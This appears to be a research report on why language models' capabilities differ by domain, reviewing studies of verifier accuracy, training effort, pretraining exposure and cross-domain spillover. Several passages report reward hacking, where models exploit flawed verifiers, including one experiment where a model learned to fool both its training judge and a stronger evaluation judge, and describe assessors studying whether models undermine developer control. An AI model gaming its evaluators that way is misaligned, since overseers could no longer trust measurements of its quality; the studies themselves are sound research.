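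In an earlier evaluation by NIST, one model scored 91.9% on a set of mathematics contest problems and 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Another scored 66.7% on both. The first model was 25.2 points ahead in mathematics and 3.7 behind in software, so its relative position was 28.9 points better in mathematics. Differences in the models' general strength or the subjects' general difficulty can't produce that gap. Something must have helped one model in one particular subject, perhaps its developer's choice of training. Computers can grade both tests, so models' profiles can vary this much without any difference in automatic checkability.

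Fixed effects also remove the effect of verifiability, which is a property of the domain. The regression therefore can't show how much better models would be at contracts if contracts were as easy to check as code, but it can show whether effort raises scores more in domains that are easier to check. If an extra unit of effort adds 2 points in coding and half a point in contract drafting, effort and verifiability reinforce each other.

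Data would be scarce here as well. Four developers and six domains give 24 scores, but estimating the fixed effects leaves only 15 independent comparisons, and shared training methods would reduce that number further. Developers also invest more where they are already strong, as Anthropic did with coding. Fixed effects would not correct for this, because they remove a developer's general strength but not its advantage in one domain.

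Developers may also learn from each other's models. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of *distilling* Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's best outputs. The article gives this as a possible reason K3 was further behind in hacking. That would make sense if Fable refused to help with attacks and so produced few examples to copy. If the accusation is true, some of K3's ability in other domains came from Anthropic's work, which a record of Moonshot's spending would not include.

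### The records that would help most

Developers could answer many of these questions from their own records. The most useful record would list, for each domain, the training tasks and computing power by date, the verifier used, and the model's success rate before training. The dates would show whether a new verifier came before or after an increase in computing power.

The record should also include the reasons for choosing a domain, written when the company made the decision. Amodei's later explanation of Anthropic's focus on coding is useful, but he gave it knowing that coding had succeeded. A planning document might show that the company chose a domain because its tests were fast, because a customer asked for it, or because an engineer happened to have a free month, and this last case would come close to a natural experiment.

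Records of domains a company tried and abandoned would be more valuable than either of these. The table below shows two hypothetical companies with the same successes but different failures.

| Company | Easy-to-check domains tried | Successes | Hard-to-check domains tried | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The public sees six successes in easy-to-check domains and two in hard-to-check ones at each company. At X, training worked in 75% of the easy domains and 25% of the hard ones, so success was closely linked to ease of checking. At Y, training worked in a third of each, and easy domains produced more successes only because the company tried more of them.

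A company may give up on a hard-to-check domain after a month because nobody can tell whether the model is improving, but work on an easy-to-check one for a year. To be useful, a list of failures should therefore include how much the company spent on each domain before it stopped, and whether it stopped because the checker was unreliable, the model didn't learn despite a good checker, or customers lost interest. A domain where a good checker and a large budget produced almost no improvement would be strong evidence that data or task structure matters.

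Companies occasionally publish failures. DeepSeek's report on R1 includes a short section on two training methods that didn't work, though it covers methods rather than domains.

### What assessors inside the companies could see

By late 2026, independent assessors were working inside Anthropic and preparing to start at OpenAI. They could in principle see records that the companies won't publish, but their assignments concern safety.

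Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six members received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. This is probably the best access any outsider has had to the relevant files. However, Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly, and the company had already redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of research speed. Even if METR saw a breakdown by domain, it might not be free to publish it.

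OpenAI chose four assessors, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on their task. It includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. The assignments themselves are narrower:

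| Assessor | Agreed work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

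METR's assignment comes closest to covering training effort. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will be able to sample the model's recorded attempts at training tasks from that run. A small random sample would be enough to estimate the mix of domains. If 40% of 1,000 sampled attempts were coding, the true share would very likely be between 37% and 43%. Weighting attempts by length would also give a rough estimate of how computing power was divided among domains. But METR has agreed to look for misbehaviour, and records from one training run don't show why OpenAI chose those domains or which ones it had already abandoned.

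The other terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working for four months. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly too much for a definite finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more limited.

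The main outside proposal for such assessments also omits training effort by domain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment. These priorities are sensible for preventing harm, but they give an assessor no particular reason to ask why a company stopped training on legal drafting, for example.

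A study of uneven capability might disclose less about companies than they fear. An assessor could run the fixed-effects regression on private records and publish only the estimated effect of effort and its margin of error. For abandoned domains, it would be enough to publish counts like those in the table of companies X and Y, without names or budgets. The assessor would need records from several companies, because with only one company's records they couldn't separate the effects of its habits from those of the domains' properties.

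## Training experiments that change only how answers are checked

Researchers who train small open-weight models themselves don't need a company's records, because they control how much training each model gets and how its answers are checked. In the simplest experiment, they train several copies of one model on the same problems, with the same number of attempts and the same computing power. They train one copy with an accurate verifier and the others with versions they have made less accurate by a known amount. After training, they use the accurate verifier to test every copy on new problems.

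Only the verifier differs between training runs, so effort, data and task structure can't explain a difference in the results. The experiment therefore measures the verifier's controlled direct effect, which is its effect when effort is held fixed. Here effort is fixed at a few hundred or a few thousand training steps on a small model, far less than a large developer would use.

The design also needs a domain that already has an accurate verifier, because without one the researchers couldn't tell which scores they had made wrong. Nearly all these experiments therefore use mathematics or code.

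### How errors weaken the training signal

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers rejected. One number combines them:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is the average score of right answers minus the average score of wrong ones. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers average 0.9 points and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and when J is below 0, it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

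In the earlier example, 4 of 16 attempts were right, and each success counted for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. With this flawed verifier, the group's average score is 0.375, so a right answer counts for +0.525 on average and a wrong one for −0.175. Both are 0.7 times their original size. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J without changing its direction.

The most widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides these numbers by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the gap between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ. In a large group with the same proportions, the errors raise σ from 0.43 to 0.48, and the gap falls to 63% of its original size, compared with 70% without the division.

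Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to describe how the share of wrong answers, *p*, changes as training proceeds:

rate of change of *p* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate. The last factor makes learning slow when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The sign of J sets the direction, so *p* falls towards zero when J is positive, stays constant when J is zero, and rises towards one when J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise affects how quickly a model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. With a J of 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

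If this is right, verifier accuracy and effort multiply, as they did in the invented domains, where capability was verifiability times effort. Extra training could then make up for a mediocre verifier, but no amount would help when J is zero.

### Coding with a damaged verifier

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and evaluated it on 594 others. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. They ran each setting five times, with each run lasting 1,410 steps, or two passes through the training problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the evaluation problems on its first attempt.

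| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

With equal training, a model whose verifier had a J of 0.7 improved about 73% as much as one with a perfect verifier. This is direct evidence that verifier accuracy affects capability, but the runs were too short to show whether the models with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up.

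The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how well training works. If a model is right 13% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 70% of wrong ones, only about 17% of the answers it rewards are right. A verifier that instead rejects 70% of right answers rewards far fewer attempts, but every one it rewards is right. The paper links the difference to a formula for the last stage of training, but that formula favours the first verifier, which did worse.

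The bottom row is also odd because a J of −0.1, though a weak signal, changed the model more than a perfect verifier did. The paper suggests that answers may have grown past the length limit and automatically scored zero, which would have made the true J lower than −0.1.

### How much random error models tolerate

Wrong scores have done much less harm in mathematics experiments. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and reversed the scores of all attempts at a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, but the model's peak score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was still 72.0%, against 75.9% with correct scores. The model started at about 5%, so it made about 95% of the improvement it made with correct scores. With 50% reversed, J is zero, and training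 failed.

In another run from the same paper, the model earned points for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, and nobody checked its answers. It peaked at 70.2%. Most of the rise from 5% must therefore have come from bringing out skills the model had learned earlier, which even a poor signal can do. This is a reason not to read the result above as evidence that accuracy hardly matters.

Random rewards can sometimes raise test scores too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised another Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, so only 7.7 points of the improvement depended on the rewards being correct. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One suspected cause is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given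 the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 55% of MATH-500, while a Llama model could do so for 4%. Researchers still disagree about the explanation, but any experiment of this kind needs a comparison group trained on random rewards.

Other models fail with fewer scoring errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the mathematics experiment when 30% of questions had reversed scores, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's low tolerance to weak reasoning ability, and note that it did poorly even with correct scores. Similarly, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models could cope with misleading rewards on tasks where they were already strong, but that such rewards gave no meaningful improvement on tasks where they were weak.

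How the errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. When they reversed every test result for a random 20% of groups of attempts, the model's average score stayed within one point of its score with correct tests. At 30% it was two points lower, and above 30% it fell substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at 20% and 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

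Reversing the scores of 10% of individual attempts appeared to do more harm, lowering the peak score by about four points, though most of these comparisons had only one or two runs. One likely reason is that a group in which every attempt succeeds normally provides no training signal, and still provides none if all its scores flip together. If a single score flips, however, training pushes the model away from a correct answer.

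These errors are all random, whereas a faulty answer key produces the same error every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the answer key for mathematics problems with a model's own wrong answers. They first found that about 16% of the "wrong" answers in an earlier study's data were right, which had made training on bad data look less harmful than it was. With those removed, training on a completely wrong key led to a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on a correct one. A key with 10% wrong answers lowered the average score across several tests by 1.5 points.

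They also repaired a real verifier by finding and correcting errors in 62% of a sample of 600 training questions that ask a model to write a database query. Five models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. This is one of the better estimates of how much a verifier's accuracy matters in practice, because people made these errors by accident, not for an experiment.

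### Errors that models learn to exploit

Using J assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same during training. They can change if the model can discover what makes the verifier accept a wrong answer. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a loophole the model rarely used at first can eventually account for most of its rewarded answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on arithmetic with long decimal numbers, where they could calculate every correct answer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 500 steps each, with different flaws in the verifier. With a clean verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

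Random errors mostly delayed learning. Consistent false negatives also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Consistent false positives were worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, nearly all wrong answers were passing by about step 50, J had fallen almost to zero, and progress stopped.

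Other flaws made the verifier accept any answer with a particular surface feature. Gupta and Joshi report that one of these left a model at 64% and another drove it down to 0.6%, compared with 86% for a clean verifier. The difference depended on whether answers with the feature tend to be right. If they do, the model can keep reasoning well while it collects undeserved points, but if they tend to be wrong, training teaches it a habit that ruins its answers. How often the feature appears at the start of training also matters, because a model can't learn from something it never does.

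The verifier's initial error rate was therefore a poor guide to how much its errors harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly right answers that the verifier accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but results got worse. An analyst who measures J only once, before training, could rank these two verifiers in the wrong order.

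Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to reduce a plateau to a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They use this distinction to explain most of the apparent contradictions between studies. Those reporting harmless noise usually flip scores at random, while those reporting destructive noise use wrong answer keys or exploitable flaws. But random noise isn't always harmless. In one study with a fixed training budget, it lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model, although the training setup may explain part of that loss. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen and most of the tasks were mathematical.

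### Real tests with real gaps

Artificial flaws may be easier or harder to exploit than the ones in ordinary software tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two existing sets of tests for the same 250 Python problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and accepts some wrong programs. The replacement set has about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criterion for success before seeing the results.

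One group of models trained with the original tests and the other with the replacements. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the starting conditions of the five runs in each group, and the 400 training steps. Both groups were then scored on 292 new problems using the larger kind of test set.

The models trained with better tests ended only 0.20 points ahead of those trained with the original tests. The 95% upper limit on their advantage was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 1.5 points as minor. During training, however, the models with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward, so the weaker tests inflated reward without making the models noticeably worse.

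The models also did not learn to exploit the gaps in the weak tests. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the better tests throughout training. Samples from the untrained models already contained the same kinds of mistake, so training with the weak tests seems to have rewarded existing errors without introducing new ones. An audit found that 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the better tests were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model, such as faults in the extra tests. Two other model families showed the same main patterns. Further runs of 800 steps showed no increase in exploitation, though for one family a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected.

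The near-zero effect is not very surprising, because training improved both groups by only about two points on the new problems. If the original tests accepted 20% of wrong programs and learning slowed in proportion to J, we'd expect a loss of about 0.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with these data. The study is good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests don't seriously harm short training runs of small models, but it doesn't show that they would remain harmless over a run that raised scores by 30 points.

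### Giving hard-to-check work a better verifier

The reverse of these experiments is more relevant to contracts and essays. It takes a domain that is hard to check and gives some copies of a model a better verifier, such as a stronger model as judge or a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time.

Lv and colleagues ran nearly this experiment on open-ended requests for help. They trained three scoring models on people's preferences, stopping training at different points so that the scorers agreed with people 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. If the scorers' errors were balanced, these rates correspond to a J of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They used each scorer to train a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B, and had GPT-4o compare the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the best scorer beat the model trained with the middle scorer by a net 4% of comparisons,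 and beat the model trained with the worst scorer by a net 25%.

A better verifier seems to improve hard-to-check work, with most of the benefit coming from replacing a bad verifier with a moderate one. But the weaker verifiers were also less decisive, giving most answers a score near the middle, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of decisiveness from that of accuracy.

Replacing tests with a judge also shows what coding might look like if it were hard to check. Plesner and colleagues asked language models to predict, without running each program, whether it would pass its tests. The model being trained scored 0.49 before training, 0.90 after training with real tests, 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The larger judge preserved over 90% of the improvement, although there was only one run with each judge. The judges could also read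 the actual tests, and someone judging a legal argument would have nothing equivalent.

Rubrics have given encouraging but ambiguous results. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues on medical questions. Models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, while models trained with rubrics written without such answers scored 32.0. Better criteria therefore improved results within the same subject. In another study, training with a checklist judge produced better models than training with specialised scoring models, even though the checklist judge was less accurate on a standard test of judges.

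J helps show how much accuracy differs between easy and hard domains. The error rates below all come from studies that Gupta and Joshi cite.

| Verifier and task | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

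The medical and science figures measure how often the judge agreed with a panel of stronger models about individual criteria. They don't measure whether an answer that meets the criteria is good, so it is probably too optimistic to conclude from them that medical writing is almost as easy to verify as mathematics, or that even a weak judge could be used to train models on it nearly as well.

The medical study found this problem. As training with the weak judge went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge prevented the rise. Yet when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts. The stronger judge had applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out things that mattered.

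In a 2026 experiment with judges that reason before scoring, the trained model learned to write answers that fooled both the judge used in training and the more capable judge reserved for measuring the model's real quality. Arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because a calculator can check the answers. In a hard-to-check domain, the researcher needs people to do the final grading, preferably experts who did not help write the rubric.

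A verifier can also become less accurate as the model it checks improves. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. A judge that works well for today's models might therefore have a J close to zero for their successors, and hard-to-check domains could fall further behind even if verifiers stayed the same.

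### The parts of verifiability these experiments leave out

The results support the claim that one aspect of verifiability, the accuracy of the verifier, affects capability. They don't show that moderate differences in accuracy produce very large gaps between domains. According to the theory, cutting J from 1 to 0.5 with random errors has about the same effect as halving the training. Training effort can differ between domains by much more than that. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had about eleven times as many search tasks as general ones. Accuracy could still explain a large gap if verifiers in hard-to-check domains are nearly useless or easy to exploit.

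Accuracy is also only one of Wei's five properties, and the experiments on mathematics and code keep most of the others favorable to training. A verifier that has been made less accurate can still score thousands of attempts within seconds. An expert reading contracts may be more accurate but much worse for training, because the expert works far more slowly.

Suppose an expert's verdict costs $100 and has a J of 0.9, while a model judge's verdict costs 10 cents and has a J of 0.5. A budget of $10,000 buys 100 verdicts from the expert or 100,000 from the judge. Multiplying the number of verdicts by J gives 90 for the expert and 50,000 for the judge. This example uses invented figures, ignores the cost of producing the attempts, and assumes that the model being trained can't exploit the judge. But it suggests that the number of affordable checks could easily matter more than the accuracy of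 each.

An experiment on cost would give every copy of the model the same checking budget instead of the same number of scored attempts. An experiment on delay would withhold each score for a set number of steps, so that the model learned from attempts made by an older version of itself. DeepSeek found that delay matters in practice when it used slow software tests.

Disagreement over standards is harder to study, because J can't be calculated until someone decides which answers are right. Suppose two groups of lawyers review the same drafts, and each group rejects 30% of the drafts the other accepts and accepts 30% of those the other rejects. A verifier that matches one group perfectly then has a J of only 0.4 by the other group's standards. Researchers could train a separate copy of the model on each group's verdicts and a third on a mixture of both, then ask both groups to grade all three.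 If each group prefers the copy trained on its own verdicts, the obstacle is the lack of a shared goal, which a more accurate verifier won't fix.

Models' tolerance of poor scores in mathematics may not carry over to other domains either. Qwen could learn from such scores because it had already learned a great deal of mathematics, while Llama, whose mathematical skills were weaker, could not. A model that has seen few good contracts might need a much better verifier than one that has seen millions. The importance of verifiability would then depend on the training data, and only a crossed design that varies both could measure that dependence.

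## Training experiments that equalise effort and vary data

Developers choose to spend more on training models to code than to draft contracts. A researcher can remove that difference by training a model on the same number of problems in every domain. If the model still improves much more in some domains than in others, the number of problems can't be the reason.

### Equal training in six domains

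Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and tabular reasoning (answering questions about tables). They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on each domain's problems and another on all 18,000, then tested every copy in all six domains. They did this with the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

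The model improved substantially at mathematics, code and science even when trained only on other domains. It improved much less at logic, simulation and tabular tasks unless it trained on them directly. In a larger run from the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39.4 out of 100 on zebra puzzles, which require combining clues to work out, for example, who owns the zebra. Three other models built from the same base, but trained on mathematics or mostly scientific questions, scored 1.0 or less, although two of them beat the six-domain model on MATH-500.

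All answers were checked automatically, by programs in five domains and by a small language model that compared answers with a reference in science. Differences in ease of checking therefore can't explain why zebra puzzles needed their own training and MATH-500 did not.

Some of the apparent difference between domains may be due to the difficulty of the tests. Within mathematics and code, scores on the easier tests rose readily with training on other subjects, while scores on harder ones, such as the AIME mathematics contest, rose much less. The lowest starting scores, which included those on a logic test and a simulation test, barely rose.

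### The same problems in a different order

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Domains Interact* with a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They trained each copy of the model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, with 15 passes through the problems and eight attempts at each. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test during training.

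| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **25.7** | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | **27.3** | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | **76.6** | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | **26.7** |

Training on logic problems improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but mathematics training improved performance in logic less than an eighth as much as logic training did.

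Yang and colleagues then trained models on one domain after another. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. The later mathematics training undid much of what that model had learned from the science problems.

Order mattered even more with three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average of 70.0% across the three tests, while the reverse order gave 56.3%. A model trained on all three together averaged 71.9%. These models received the same problems and the same number of passes, so complete records of their effort by domain would be identical. To explain the differences in scores, an analyst would also need to know when each model was trained on each domain.

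### Why prior exposure is still a guess

Both papers suggest that *pretraining*, a model's initial training on general text, may explain this. Qwen's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, so almost any later practice might bring out mathematical skills the models already had, whereas a model pretrained on few zebra puzzles would have to learn to solve them from scratch.

Some evidence supports this explanation. When Cheng and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models many attempts at each AIME problem, the untrained model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. Training had mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needed to find solutions it could already find. On zebra puzzles, by contrast, training enabled the model to solve puzzles that the untrained one did not solve even with many attempts. The random-reward experiments, in which a Qwen model's mathematics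 scores rose without useful feedback, also fit this explanation.

But neither paper measured how much of each subject the models had seen. Each also used a single family of models, so every domain had one fixed level of exposure, along with its own difficulty, format and structure. The collinearity problem therefore remains, because the researchers controlled the amount of training but not the prior data.

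Other explanations fit the table about as well. The logic problems all concern an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. Training on thousands of them gives the model practice at one narrow type of problem, which could explain the gain of 76.6 points. Mathematics may also share more steps with other subjects than puzzles do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of exposure from the effects of overlapping knowledge or the dynamics of the training method.

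Learning to present answers properly can't account for much of the models' improvement in mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of the same Qwen3-4B base model on MATH-500. Before training, 1.8% of its answers had correct reasoning but bad formatting, while 26.6% had faulty reasoning. Four kinds of training cut the share with faulty reasoning to between 19.6% and 21.6%.

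### When training in one domain changes another

Any estimate of the effect of effort based on developers' records depends on the assumption that training in one domain does not affect capability in the others. Statisticians call this assumption *no interference*, and spillovers between domains violate it.

Suppose one developer trains Yang and colleagues' model only on mathematics and another trains it only on logic. Their models would gain 25.7 and 24.2 points in mathematics, so an analyst comparing the two companies would conclude that mathematics training added only 1.5 points, even with perfect records of each company's effort. Compared with an untrained model, it added 25.7. In logic, comparing the two companies gives a gain of 67.6 points from logic training, which is much closer to the 76.6 gained over an untrained model. Spillover therefore hides the effect of effort most in domains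 like mathematics, which benefit from training on almost anything.

The analyst could count training in other domains as a fraction of training in the tested domain. Logic training raised the mathematics score 94% as much as mathematics training did (24.2 divided by 25.7), but mathematics training raised the logic score only 12% as much as logic training did. However, these gains can't be added together. Training on logic, mathematics and science in turn brought the mathematics score to 84.0%, hardly more than the 82.8% from mathematics alone.

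Spillovers can also be harmful. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model's average on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. A version already trained to follow instructions lost only 2.3 points from the same Countdown training. Training the first model on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers instead raised its MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%.

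A discount estimated on one model may be wrong for another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that identical mathematics training moved Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many other tasks. Studies also disagree about training on several domains together. Cheng and colleagues found little interference among six domains, but in *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained on a mixture of four domains performed worse than models trained on each domain separately. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes a commercial model, reports that training on domains in sequence eroded earlier gains, so the developers mixed four broad domains at every stage.

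Developers may choose to train on a domain because doing so improves performance in others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a training schedule that favours such domains. A company that followed it might train heavily on algebra regardless of whether customers want it. Its records would then show where training is most useful overall, rather than where the company most wants to improve.

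### Changing what a model has seen

Researchers can only test the hypothesis about exposure by varying the exposure themselves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch, so that they knew all the data each model was trained on.

The experiments used arithmetic word problems generated by a program. Each problem begins as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. The number of operations needed to reach the answer determines the problem's difficulty. The program then turns the network into a story, so the same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

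The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The pretraining data included problems of every difficulty, from 2 operations to 20, for one kind of story, but only the simplest problems for the other. The researchers varied how common these simple problems were. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half from each kind of story. A model passed a test problem if at least one of 128 attempts got the answer and every step right.

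When the second kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning did not produce the skill in those stories. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, although they had seen only two-operation problems of that kind in pretraining.

The checker, the amount of reinforcement learning and the underlying calculations were identical in this experiment, so only prior exposure to data could have caused the difference. The result also suggests that a minimum amount of data may be essential, and that data beyond that may add less. If so, a domain with very little written material might fail to improve however well a developer can check the answers.

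It doesn't establish that Qwen lacked exposure to zebra puzzles, or how much exposure to legal drafting a model would need. The 1% figure comes from an artificial world in which the two kinds of story differ only in their wording, whereas a contract and a computer program differ in much more than wording.

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, made a similar change to ordinary models. They mid-trained models on about 27 billion tokens that included mathematics and code, with or without science. They then applied reinforcement learning to each version, again with or without science problems. The table shows scores on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code only.

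| Model | No science in mid-training | Gain | Science in mid-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 19.5 → 23.1 | 3.5 | 21.0 → 34.0 | 13.0 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 19.0 → 35.5 | 16.5 | 29.1 → 52.9 | 23.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.0 → 29.1 | 13.1 | 24.1 → 40.9 | 16.8 |

In all three models, practice in mathematics and code improved science performance more when the model had already seen science data, as the exposure hypothesis predicts. Adding science problems to the reinforcement learning made little further difference (−1.3 to +2.0 points), whichever mid-training the model had received.

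The result doesn't show that data matters more than practice in general, because the researchers did not equalise the two. The science material also consisted of worked reasoning, so it taught models both the facts and how to approach such questions. Random guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%, so models that scored below that were probably failing to give usable answers to some questions. Part of the later gain may have come from models learning to give usable answers.

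### A crossed design

None of these experiments varied how well the verifier worked. Yin and colleagues came closer by varying both the problems and the scoring method. Training on mathematics problems with an exact check of the answer raised the MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on mathematics problems scored instead by a model trained on people's preferences, which never saw the correct answers, raised it to 78.8%. Training on ordinary chat requests with the same scoring model raised it to 79.2%.

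The results were different for open-ended conversation. On Arena-Hard, where another model compares answers to varied requests with those of an older GPT-4, the model started at 26.5%. Mathematics training raised its score to 64.2% with the exact check and 65.8% with the scoring model, while chat training raised it to 79.4%. Chat training couldn't be run with the exact check because chat requests have no answer key. Prior data was also the same in every run.

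A full crossed design would vary verifier quality, prior data and training effort, each at two levels.

| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier quality | A small judge model with no reference answer | A program, or a strong judge with an expert's reference answer and criteria |
| Prior data | Mid-training on general text | Mid-training of the same length, with part of the text replaced by material from the domain |
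| Training effort | 60 steps of reinforcement learning | 600 steps |

Three factors at two levels each give eight combinations. Running every combination 3 times in each of 8 domains takes 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 runs. Each run trains a model on one domain, and the researchers then test it on all eight, which measures spillover between domains without extra training.

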